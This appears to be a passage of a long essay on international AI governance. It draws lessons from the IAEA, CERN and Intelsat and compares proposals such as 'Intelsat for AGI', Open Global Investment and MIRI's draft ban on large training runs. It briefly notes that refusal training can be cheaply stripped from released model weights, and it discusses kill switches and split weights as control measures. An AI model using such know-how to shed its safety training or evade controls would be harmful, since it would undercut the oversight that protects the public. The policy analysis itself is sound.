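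Iraq showed how a country could deceive the inspectors. It was a member of the treaty, and inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that it had also been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at a site they had been visiting. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but only in states that accept it.

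In North Korea, the inspectors detected the problem, but governments failed to stop the country from building a bomb. In 1992 the agency's samples showed that North Korea had probably produced more plutonium than it had declared. It refused a special inspection the next year. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for several years but then collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

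About 14 years passed between the suspicious samples and the test, and other governments still did not find a solution. If a country broke an AI agreement during an intelligence explosion, other governments might have only months to find one.

Governments can also ignore inspectors who are right. In March 2003 the agency reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later and found no such programme.

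### CERN

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European states founded it in 1954 because none could easily afford a large particle accelerator alone and they wanted to stop their best physicists from leaving for the United States. They shared the cost, the machines and the results.

Each member state has one vote on CERN's governing council, and richer members pay more. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the organization to publish its results or make them generally available. As a result, members have hardly anything to hide from one another, and the main thing to check is whether they have paid. Spain left in 1969 and came back in 1983 without endangering the others.

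CERN has been a scientific success. Its researchers discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, and Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there in 1989. But CERN never had a monopoly on particle physics research. The United States had its own accelerators, and the Soviet Union and its allies founded a rival laboratory at Dubna in 1956.

CERN is good evidence that governments can share expensive equipment for decades, but much weaker evidence that they could share a technology that might decide wars. Its results have little military or commercial value, which makes openness easy. A joint AI project that published everything, including its model weights, would give its most powerful systems to anyone with the chips to run them.

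### Intelsat

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat) is the best example of countries sharing a technology with commercial and strategic value. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States set it up with its allies in the 1960s, and recommends it as a model for a joint AGI project.

The United States had a large technical lead and could have built a satellite network alone, and no ally was pressing it hard to share. But the Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success that would impress developing countries. He also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, whose planned system would mainly have served rich countries. European governments considered building a rival, realised they lacked the technology, and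 decided to negotiate for the best terms they could get.

In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries on a global satellite communications system. In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that founded Intelsat. Members invested in the system and paid to use it. They received a return on their investment and free access to inventions and technical data, and their companies could win contracts if they offered competitive prices and quality. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build it.

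Votes depended on how much each country was likely to use the satellites, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the vote. Its share would fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5%, so the other members together could not outvote it.

The allies still had some influence. For 14 kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed at least some European support. If 60 days passed without agreement, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, and the United States could then go ahead with the support of those three countries. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

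The United States got these favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them. Talks on permanent agreements began in 1969, and the agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of the votes at 40%, however much the country used the system. Intelsat took over management from COMSAT after a transition that lasted until 1979, and members gained a procedure for setting up separate regional networks.

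| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1964 | Interim agreements give the United States 60.1% of the votes |
| 1965 | Intelsat launches its first satellite |
| 1969 | Its network reaches every inhabited continent, in time for the Moon landing |
| 1973 | Permanent agreements cap the American share at 40% |
| 1984 | President Reagan allows American companies to compete with Intelsat |
| 2001 | Intelsat becomes a private company |

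Intelsat's members had little need for inspectors, because a rival satellite is easy to see and, at first, almost nobody else could launch one. From 1965 the US government refused to launch communications satellites that did not belong to Intelsat. The Soviet Union set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. It then lost business to national and regional satellites and to fibre-optic cables, and the United States had less reason to support it after the Cold War ended.

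Forethought reasonably calls Intelsat a proof of concept for a joint project in a strategically important technology, but Intelsat left out the most sensitive part of that technology. Armed forces built their own classified satellites, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them. An AGI project would be harder to divide this way because AI's military and civilian uses overlap so much.

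The promise to renegotiate might also be worth less for AGI. European countries accepted a weak position in 1964 because they expected American dominance to decline and their own bargaining power to grow. If AGI let the United States increase its lead, its partners would be weaker by the second round of talks. Forethought accepts that the United States might then be less willing to make such a trade.

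### Does the comparison with AI hold?

Most of these cases are only partly like AI. The table below compares them on features that affect whether states can agree to share or limit a technology.

| Case | Military importance | Main developers | What outsiders could check | Did the leader need its partners? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Very high | Governments | Mines and plants, if a closed country let them in | No, the United States already had the bomb |
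| US-British project | Very high | Governments | Only what each partner chose to show | For uranium and scientists in wartime, and less later |
| IAEA and NPT | Very high | Mostly governments | Declared nuclear material | Yes, because the superpowers needed others to give up the bomb |
| CERN | Very low | Publicly funded scientists | Almost everything | Yes, because no member could easily pay alone |
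| Intelsat | Moderate | Governments and companies | Satellites and launches | Partly, for ground stations and radio frequencies |
| Frontier AI | Potentially very high | Private companies | Large data centres and, with more difficulty, chips | Yes, the United States needs allies to make advanced chips |

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons about AI. Many critics think the two technologies are too different for the comparison to be useful. The most common objection is that AI is software. A bomb requires kilograms of material that is hard to produce and can be weighed, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights without the owner noticing.

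Supporters of the comparison reply that governments could control chips in the way they control uranium, because advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that each item on an international control list for nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. A site for the largest training runs would also be hard to hide. The same paper estimated that the largest run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people.

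But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and a state could train a model at several smaller sites if the technical problems proved manageable. Chip controls also do little about a model that has already been released, because its files can be copied in a way that a bomb cannot. They are therefore better suited to slowing the creation of new frontier models than to stopping existing ones from spreading.

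Another objection is that companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades. *Silicon Sovereigns* adds that bodies like the United Nations are often badly suited to direct participation by companies, and often strongly opposed to it. Intelsat is a counterexample. AT&T had done some of the most important early research on communications satellites, yet Congress gave the global system to COMSAT. Telephone and telegraph companies owned half of COMSAT's shares and the public owned the other half. The president appointed three of its 15 directors.

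Still, Congress acted before AT&T had built a global satellite network, and the US government owned the only American rockets that could launch the satellites. AI companies already sell their models around the world and own most of the chips they need. A government that wanted to merge them into an international project would have to buy them out, compel them by law or offer them something better.

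AI also has far more uses than nuclear technology, and many of them are harmless. The experts of 1946 hoped to separate dangerous uses from peaceful ones by denaturing fuel. AI developers try something similar when they train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have a model's weights can often remove this training cheaply. Hatz describes a suggestion that engineers make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart, so that inspectors could check one kind without examining everything. This would help only if the restricted systems differed in a way that a government could not easily disguise.

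People also disagree about how dangerous AI is. After Hiroshima nobody could doubt what an atomic bomb would do to a city, but the accident risks from AI are subtle, and the case for them depends more on theory. Several works in the review give this as a reason an agreement on AI would be harder. The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that agreeing about the danger would not be enough, since Stalin knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima and responded by building one.

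A less familiar but possibly more serious difference is that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off, because a country that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back gains little from more bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the value of better AI would level off. If they are right, the leading countries may never reach the kind of stalemate that made the NPT attractive to both superpowers. Boudreaux and colleagues also think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

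Time is also short. The IAEA began work 12 years after Hiroshima, the NPT took effect after 25, and the Additional Protocol came after 52. Intelsat took only two years from the American law to the signed agreement, largely because the United States had a strong lead, negotiated with a few allies and postponed the hardest questions. The United States also kept the talks outside the United Nations, where it feared Soviet delays. An AI agreement that left out China could be quick for the same reasons, but it would do little to end a race with China.

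Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides precise terms for deterrence and arms control, helps people recognise plans that are likely to fail, and makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. The argument is convincing when the comparison is used as a warning. The Baruch Plan, for example, is a good reason to expect trouble with any agreement that requires the weaker side to reveal its secrets first.

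History is less useful for showing that a particular design would work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) bases its draft treaty on earlier agreements, but acknowledges that precedent for a measure shows governments can adopt it, not that the measure will achieve its aim.

Intelsat's history also gives some idea of how long a physical bottleneck can last. In the 1960s Europe had no rocket that could launch communications satellites, and France and Germany used an American rocket to launch a regional satellite in 1974. Europe launched its first Ariane rocket in 1979, and its regional satellite organisation had a satellite in orbit by 1983. China is now trying to make advanced AI chips without foreign equipment. If it succeeds, the United States and its allies will no longer be able to use access to chips to persuade it to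 join an agreement or keep to one.

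## What would an international organisation that builds AI look like?

Governments that wanted to build AI together would have to settle who could join, whether anyone else could build the same systems, who would hold the model weights and who would get the benefits. Existing proposals range from a worldwide monopoly to an ordinary company whose shares foreigners can buy.

### Four joint projects

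The strictest proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis put forward in 2023. It would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member countries would enforce a ban on anyone else doing so. It would be highly secure and would share the benefits among its members. Other developers could still build narrow AI, which does only a limited range of tasks. Getting governments to accept the ban is probably the hardest part, and the proposal does not address how to do it.

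A "CERN for AI" usually means a publicly funded laboratory that several countries run together. Some people want it to study AI safety, while others want it to train frontier models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield thinks the comparison with CERN works well for cost, because frontier AI is already too expensive for universities. He expects that, if past trends continue, a frontier training run will cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and the computers it runs on about ten times as much.

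CERN is a less useful comparison for security, because its physics has little military use. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) asks how a laboratory with international staff, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, could stop spies from taking its code and models. He also points out that creating such a laboratory would not end rival projects. The laboratory would have a monopoly only if every capable country also agreed to stop its own frontier work.

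Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and Western companies. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. His model is the F-35 fighter, which the American company Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. The programme has three tiers of partner, and those in higher tiers contribute more money in return for more of the technology, better chances to bid for contracts and earlier access to the aircraft. Belfield acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

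Belfield's proposed partnership would grow in five phases. The partners would agree on a pilot project, run it, and gradually increase their investment depending on the results. They would then absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Governments could therefore find out whether they worked well together before giving up anything important. But Belfield says that building institutions like this may take years or decades, so AGI might arrive during the pilot.

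Belfield ranks this partnership against a private project and a national one. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and preventing misuse. He puts it second for security, behind a national project, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement and don't show how large the differences are.

The most detailed design is "Intelsat for AGI", which William MacAskill describes in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models it on the satellite organisation and includes a draft treaty. The table below compares it with the other three designs.

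| Design | Members | Would it have a monopoly? | Who would hold the weights? | Who would benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Countries that sign up | Yes, through a worldwide ban on other advanced AI | The consortium | Countries that sign up |
| CERN for AI | Western allies or all countries, depending on the version | Not without a separate agreement | The laboratory | Members, and everyone else if it published its results as CERN does |
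| Allied partnership | The United States, democratic allies and Western companies | Eventually, among the partners | The partnership, at highly secure sites | Mainly the partners, perhaps according to what they paid |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, plus countries and companies that buy shares | Yes among members, with trade penalties for outsiders who compete | The founders, each with a part | Shareholders and countries that follow the rules |

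### How "Intelsat for AGI" would work

Five of MacAskill's nine proposed founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Taiwan is also essential to that industry, and Belfield includes it among his partners, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. He does not propose China as a founder either, because he presumes the United States would refuse. China and Taiwan could both buy shares later, with Taiwan using the name "Chinese Taipei".

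The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build its AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt, and eventually build superintelligence. This would probably bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts that drawback because a large lead would let the project slow down or stop at dangerous moments. On current trends, he expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and he admits that governments might find it hard to put that much into a single project.

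Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations. They would also have to accept oversight to check that they were not training the model to automate much AI research. By Belfield's figures, that threshold is 50 times the computation used to train GPT-4, and the largest training run in 2030 could exceed it a hundredfold. The project could change the threshold as the technology improved.

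Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they kept to the same limit and did not attack its members. They could buy cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products and receive a small share of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries in good standing. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

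Countries in good standing would receive 10% of the shares, half of it divided equally and half by population. If the project made an annual profit of $1 trillion and every country qualified, each would get about $260 million plus $6 per person. A small country might be very pleased with that, but a large country that feared domination by the project would care much more about whether it could trust the promise to respect its sovereignty.

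### Who would win the votes?

The United States would own 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, and other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would depend on shares, but only countries could vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and everyone else combined has only 48%, so the United States could also block any of them. Major decisions include:

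- which company builds the AI
- limits on the aims that the company gives it
- when to deploy a model or release its weights
- whether an outside country is in good standing
- how to enforce the agreement and whether to amend the treaty.

If countries owned all the shares, the United States would need another 14.7% of the votes to pass a major decision. But company shares carry no votes, so the American share of the votes would rise as companies bought in. If companies owned x% of the shares, the American share of votes cast would be

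52 / (100 − x).

The United States would hold two-thirds of the remaining votes if companies bought 22%. If they bought the whole 23%, it would have 52 of the 77 remaining votes, or about 68%.

| Who owns the 23% for sale | American share of votes cast | Could the United States reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Countries own all of it | 52% | No |
| Companies own half of it | 59% | No |
| Companies own all of it | 68% | Yes |
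| Companies own all of it, and the reserved 10% has no votes | 78% | Yes |

The last row is included because the proposal does not make clear whether the reserved shares would always carry votes. It lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so countries that received these shares without joining might have no vote. In that case, companies would need to buy only 12% of the shares to give the United States two-thirds of the votes. If unsold shares also did not count, the United States might have two-thirds at the start, before anyone had bought any of the 23%.

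As a second safeguard, MacAskill's main proposal requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to any major decision. The United States would need five other founders on its side, and any four founders could block a decision. This rule protects the smaller founders far more than their shares do, since those average less than 2% each.

The draft treaty in the appendix omits the rule and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. Under that wording, the United States could make every major decision alone if companies owned at least 22% of the shares. It could declare that another country was no longer in good standing, or amend the treaty.

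The omission may be an oversight, since MacAskill expects many of his specifics to be wrong. The treaty could easily correct it by including the founders' rule or by requiring two-thirds of all shares, including non-voting shares. It could also copy the original Intelsat, which required a fixed percentage of votes beyond the American ones.

Even a corrected treaty would leave the United States in charge of daily work, which Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents as the core idea of the plan. Other countries would have real influence over only a few major decisions, which should make the project less bureaucratic and more acceptable to the United States. But those decisions do not include starting or slowing a training run. A general safety policy would need two-thirds of the votes, but the United States could set the pace within that policy. An ally that joined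 mainly because it wanted a slower and safer intelligence explosion might have little say over the speed.

### Kill switches and split weights

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. This is meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once the project has built AGI, because a country that controlled the computers could ignore the project's votes.

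The proposal does not specify how many founders would have to act together to use a switch. If one was enough, New Zealand alone could shut down the whole project. If all nine had to agree, the switch would be useless against the United States.

Bostrom describes a compromise in which each country holds a secret key and regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which keep running only if enough messages arrive. If each of the nine founders had a key and four messages were required, the data centres would keep running if five founders stopped sending messages but shut down if a sixth stopped.

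MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept kill switches. In a footnote, Forethought offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the project's chips and can destroy only its own. A founder that thought others were cheating could reduce the project's computing power but not shut the project down. The United States might keep half of the chips, which could be enough for it to carry on alone.

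The founders would also divide the encrypted model weights between them, if engineers found a practical way to do it. Six of the nine would have to cooperate to decrypt them. MacAskill suggests a technique called Shamir's secret sharing. In a simple version, three people share a secret number, say 7, and any two of them can recover it. Someone draws a line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 with each step, then gives each person one point on it, at heights of 10, 13 and 16. Any two points determine the line and therefore its starting height. One point reveals nothing, because a line from every possible starting height passes through it. In the founders' case, each of the nine would hold a point on a curve that takes six points to determine.

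Encrypting the weights would protect a stored model well, but the project would have to decrypt them to use the model. While it ran in an American data centre, its weights would be in the memory of the chips there. Special hardware might keep the weights unreadable to the people running the building, but it would have to resist a government that had physical possession of the chips and a very strong reason to break in. The kill switches have the same weakness. Both safeguards would probably work better against a quiet theft by a few officials than against a determined American government.

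### Why governments might join

The United States could probably attempt the project alone, but would still have to pay for much of a joint one. If the reserved shares were free and the other shareholders paid in proportion to their holdings, the United States would pay about $580 billion of a $1 trillion project. That is less than paying for all of it, but more than the government would spend if it left AI to private companies.

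MacAskill thinks other benefits could matter more. Researchers from allied countries might refuse to help build an AI that left the United States wholly dominant, and some of the best American researchers might also prefer an international project. Partners could guarantee the project priority access to advanced chips. They could also agree not to sell chips or chipmaking machines to countries that broke the rules.

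Other countries could also use threats against the United States. Those in the chip supply chain could offer to supply China instead. Allies could forbid their citizens to work on American AI, close their markets to it or start a rival programme. MacAskill calls such a programme an "Airbus for AGI", after the aircraft maker that European countries created partly because they did not want an American monopoly. He also mentions cyberattacks and war.

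MacAskill accepts that most of these threats seem very unlikely today, but he expects governments to behave differently if they believe an intelligence explosion is close and could leave them with no power. If American leaders instead expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, sharing the cost would be a more important reason to cooperate. He thinks this outlook is more likely than a belief in an imminent explosion, although it makes an international project less likely.

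The choice is simpler for the other founders if the United States is going to build AGI anyway, because joining would give them some control over it and staying out would give them very little. But this argument works only if the alternative is American control. A country that expected several companies and countries to reach AGI at about the same time would lose more by agreeing to stop its own frontier work.

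MacAskill compares his project with three other ways to develop AGI:

| Alternative | Advantages of the international project | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| American government project | Limits on any one country's power, more legitimacy, benefits for other countries and perhaps a larger lead | More bureaucracy, which could lead to delay or dangerous mistakes, and more people who could leak secrets |
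| Private companies under regulation | Less racing, more time to deal with misalignment and perhaps better security | More concentrated power and less innovation |
| Project led by the United Nations | Easier to achieve, fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and no deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimacy, and a lower chance of including China, which could lead to a race or war |

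*Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* proposes one form of UN-linked project, with support from the United Nations, national governments, companies and the IEEE, an engineers' association. It lists international cooperation, centralised power and resistance from companies among the challenges, so wider membership would not remove the problems that trouble MacAskill.

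MacAskill tentatively concludes that his project is the most desirable of the feasible options, but he has several doubts. Nobody has governed anything like it before, bureaucracy could lead to poor decisions, and regulated private companies might concentrate power less. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal, because he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly weak and that companies would solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. If he is right about both, there would be less need for a monopoly that could pause development.

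### Could the project become a world government?

A project that builds AGI has to decide whose instructions the AGI will follow. MacAskill and Hadshar expect the project's governing board to have the final say by default, including the power to change any written constitution for the AI. If an intelligence explosion then made the AI powerful enough to dominate the world, the board would hold that power, and the rules that governments had written for a technical project would become the constitution of a world government. The board could give power back, for example by publishing the model, but nobody could force it to do so.

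This possibility influences several parts of the Intelsat plan. MacAskill and Hadshar think it makes government control preferable to private control, because a company's AI might obey its chief executive or largest shareholders. It also strengthens the case for putting several governments in charge. In their very simple model, a democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders all had to agree, the chance would fall to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

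The benefit depends on the voting rules. The United States can make ordinary decisions alone, so the risk for those decisions would still be 20%. If it needed the support of any five of the other eight founders, the risk would be about 0.2%. Both calculations assume that leaders turn authoritarian independently, but democracies can deteriorate at the same time, and a powerful leader can put pressure on the others.

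MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a group of democracies to a government that represents everyone, partly because they doubt the United States would accept the latter. They also argue that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from replacing one ruler with a group of democracies. Going from one person to 100 million multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. Comparing ratios makes the second step look small, but that step would give billions of people a say over a government that ruled them.

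MacAskill and Hadshar want each country to have a fixed share of the votes. If votes depended on population, a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens, or by using artificial wombs and robot carers to raise more children. If each country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. But they acknowledge that fixed shares could also become very unfair over time.

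They therefore recommend temporary rules. After AGI arrived, people would understand the problem better and could use AI to help design better rules. The draft treaty requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Five years may be far too long if an intelligence explosion takes months. The treaty has no rule for what happens if the talks fail.

Another concern is that a country outside the project might steal its model, neglect safety to catch up, or bomb its data centres if it expected the project to become a world government. MacAskill and Hadshar want the project to offer such countries large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. Benefits are easier to provide, because a country can see each year whether it has received them. A promise about how a future superintelligence will behave is much harder to check in advance.

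Some readers of their argument drew the opposite conclusion. One replied that global institutions should be able to survive many failures at once, instead of relying on a single project. Another pointed out that democratic governments have never faced a situation in which elected leaders could seize so much power so quickly. Both objections weaken the claim that governments are the better choice because they have been tested, though neither shows that private companies would be safer.

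### Keep the companies and spread the ownership

Bostrom's alternative, Open Global Investment, needs no new international organisation. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy their shares. He says this is close to the current system. In June 2025, foreigners could already buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, and large investors from friendly countries could probably negotiate stakes in private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

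In the version with a single American company, rivals such as China could also own shares, with each country perhaps limited to 20%. The American government would help the company gain a large lead and promise not to nationalise it. The company could place data centres in several countries to make seizure harder. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several, because the answer depends on whether competition or a lack of time for alignment is the greater danger.

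The plan relies on people's interest in protecting their property. If powerful people in many countries owned shares, they would have a reason to oppose a government that tried to take over the company. Rival countries would also have less reason to sabotage it. Bostrom accepts that this isn't currently enough to make those countries abandon their own AI projects. It might be enough if racing to build superintelligence came to look extremely dangerous.

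Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than an American government project. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, shared a national project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates it is about 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's company shares.

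Both figures show extreme inequality. The comparison also treats influence as if it always came with ownership, but in Bostrom's example some shares have 1,000 votes and others have one. If the founders owned 1% of the company in 1,000-vote shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom offers the votes per share only as an illustration and would like votes to be widely distributed too. Still, a company could be open to investors from every country while a handful of people controlled it.

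Bostrom thinks American property law may protect foreign partners better than a treaty would. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, and the United States cut Britain out of their joint nuclear project in 1946. But the American constitution requires the government to pay compensation if it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue in American courts.

But compensation would not give foreign shareholders any control over AGI. One of Bostrom's own examples shows this. The United States guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux in an 1868 treaty and seized them a few years later, after prospectors found gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land back. Similarly, foreign shareholders might be offered money for a company that was about to build superintelligence when they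 wanted a say in what it did.

Bostrom expects normal regulation to be too slow during an intelligence explosion, so officials might have to oversee the company by working inside it or meeting its leaders regularly. But the more closely the government is involved, the less confident foreign investors can be that the government will respect their rights.

LessWrong's *open global investment comparisons and critique*, a summary on a discussion site, estimates that governments could set up the scheme in months, compared with years for a project like CERN or Intelsat. It also reports objections that China limits foreign investment and has considerable control over its companies, and that the United States may be unable to credibly promise never to nationalise an AGI company. Other critics say the scheme changes little, does nothing about rogue AI or misuse, and does not lead towards a pause.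 Bostrom replies that governments could add measures against most of these dangers, but agrees that a pause would need a different plan.

Another objection is that the plan rewards the wrong people. Wei Dai, commenting on Bostrom's paper, argued that the founders and early investors of AGI companies had increased the risk of human extinction and should not receive a fortune for it. He had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was valued at $1 billion. By the time he wrote, it was seeking investment at a valuation of $170 billion. Bostrom answered that society should be reluctant to punish people retroactively for following the rules of its economy, though governments could tax the largest gains more heavily as long as the rates stayed well below 100%.

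### Limit only the most dangerous work

Most joint-project designs put all frontier development under one organisation. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill argues that this would stop useful work along with dangerous work. He would give the project a monopoly only on training runs that both use more than a set amount of compute and aim to produce AI that can automate much of AI research or chip design, or help create something catastrophic, such as an engineered virus.

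He focuses on AI research because automating it could cause an intelligence explosion. Companies could keep building large models for other purposes, which the draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI already allows with the project's approval.

MacAskill would also fund AI that helps people cope with rapid change. Such AI might forecast developments, advise on policy, teach officials about new technology or find agreements that benefit both sides in a dispute. Governments could offer grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy systems that reach a certain standard. A country could benefit even from a rival's access to some of these tools. For example, an AI that helped China find a treaty acceptable to both China and the United States would help the United States too.

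Governments could enforce the limits by requiring companies to get permission for each large training run, or they could allow the runs and punish any company that produced a prohibited system. The second approach would be less restrictive but riskier. Only a few companies can afford such large runs, so inspectors could test each model several times during training or even work at the company. MacAskill compares the rule to laws against financial fraud, which courts can enforce even though nobody can list every type of fraud beforehand.

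The limits would still be hard to apply, because restricted and permitted skills overlap. An AI that writes excellent software for banks can probably also write software for training AI. Anthropic relies on AI for part of its research and development, so a strict rule would affect systems that leading companies already use. MacAskill expects companies to accept the limits because they could still make large profits from other AI. That argument would be less persuasive if companies had to make their products worse at programming.

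MacAskill also warns that governments might overlook a dangerous ability, or that someone might train a permitted model to do prohibited work. This training could take far less computing power than building the original model, so it might fall below the limit on computing. The project would then have to control who could obtain and modify permitted models, as well as who could train new ones. He would accept slightly more danger from prohibited abilities in return for much better advice and forecasting, but he is unsure whether engineers can separate the two kinds of ability.

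## Could an authority limit and inspect AI without building it?

An inspection authority could limit dangerous AI work without a joint project to build AI, and it would have no model of its own for a member to steal. But it would have to find out what other people were doing with their computers and have some way to stop dangerous work. Inspectors could probably detect the largest training runs with existing methods. Small runs are much harder to find, and nobody has a reliable way to stop the United States or China from openly breaking the rules.

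### What the authority could do

The mildest power is setting standards, such as which tests a developer should run before releasing a model. National regulators would apply the standards, and the authority might only publish them and compare results.

Licensing goes further by requiring a developer to get permission before it starts. Regulators usually base the requirement on the amount of computing in a training run, since nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it exists. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield suggests that companies could begin by notifying their government of each planned frontier run. Later they would submit a risk assessment, as the builder of a nuclear power station must, and eventually a regulator could refuse permission. He expects the burden to be small, because each company makes only one or two such runs a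 year.

The authority could also inspect data centres to check that developers were keeping to their licences. Its strongest power would be to order a halt, either to one training run or to every run above a certain size.

### Three designs

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would write safety standards, check compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. It would grow out of the cooperation between national AI safety institutes, which already test frontier models. The agency would begin with remote monitoring and try out inspections only later.

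A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency some means of enforcement. Members of the agreement would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield thinks this pressure would last because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not rely on a stockpile. The rule would hardly affect other electronics, since these chips make up only about one in 400,000 of all chips. But he expects China to stay outside the agency, at least at first, so its inspectors would have no access to the United States' main rival.

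Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization in 2023. According to Belfield, it would certify whole countries, much as the international bodies for aviation and shipping check how well governments regulate those industries. The scheme relies on the threat that a country that lost its certificate could also lose trade access. Companies could more easily keep their secrets because foreign inspectors would not need to enter their data centres. However, the organisation would have to trust each government to police its own territory, and a government running a secret project would have a strong reason to lie.

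Certifiers would also have to compare very different laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical threshold to decide which models their rules cover. Most of the others rely on a written description.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by Aaron Scher and three colleagues, is much stricter. Under this draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned large training runs worldwide, possibly for decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

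| Design | What it would check | Strongest power | Main reason to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Developers and data centres | Cutting off advanced chips | Access to chips |
| Trager and colleagues' certification | National regulators | Withdrawing a country's certificate | Access to trade |
| MIRI's draft | Chips, chip factories, training runs and researchers | A worldwide ban, backed by force | Access to chips, and fear of sanctions or attack |

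### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft measures a training run by the total number of calculations in it.

| Training run | Size in calculations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| New model | More than 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | More than 10²³ | Ban |

The upper limit is about a twentieth of the computing used for GPT-4, a third of that used for DeepSeek's V3 model, and a thousandth of the threshold in MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI". Companies could keep running their existing models, and the authority could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

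Scher and his co-authors call these numbers their best guesses. They set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because developers will get more out of the same amount of computing by the time any treaty takes effect.

The draft would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s to keep the chips in a facility open to inspectors. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that data centres commonly use for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their property, and many could use it remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

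### Registering chips

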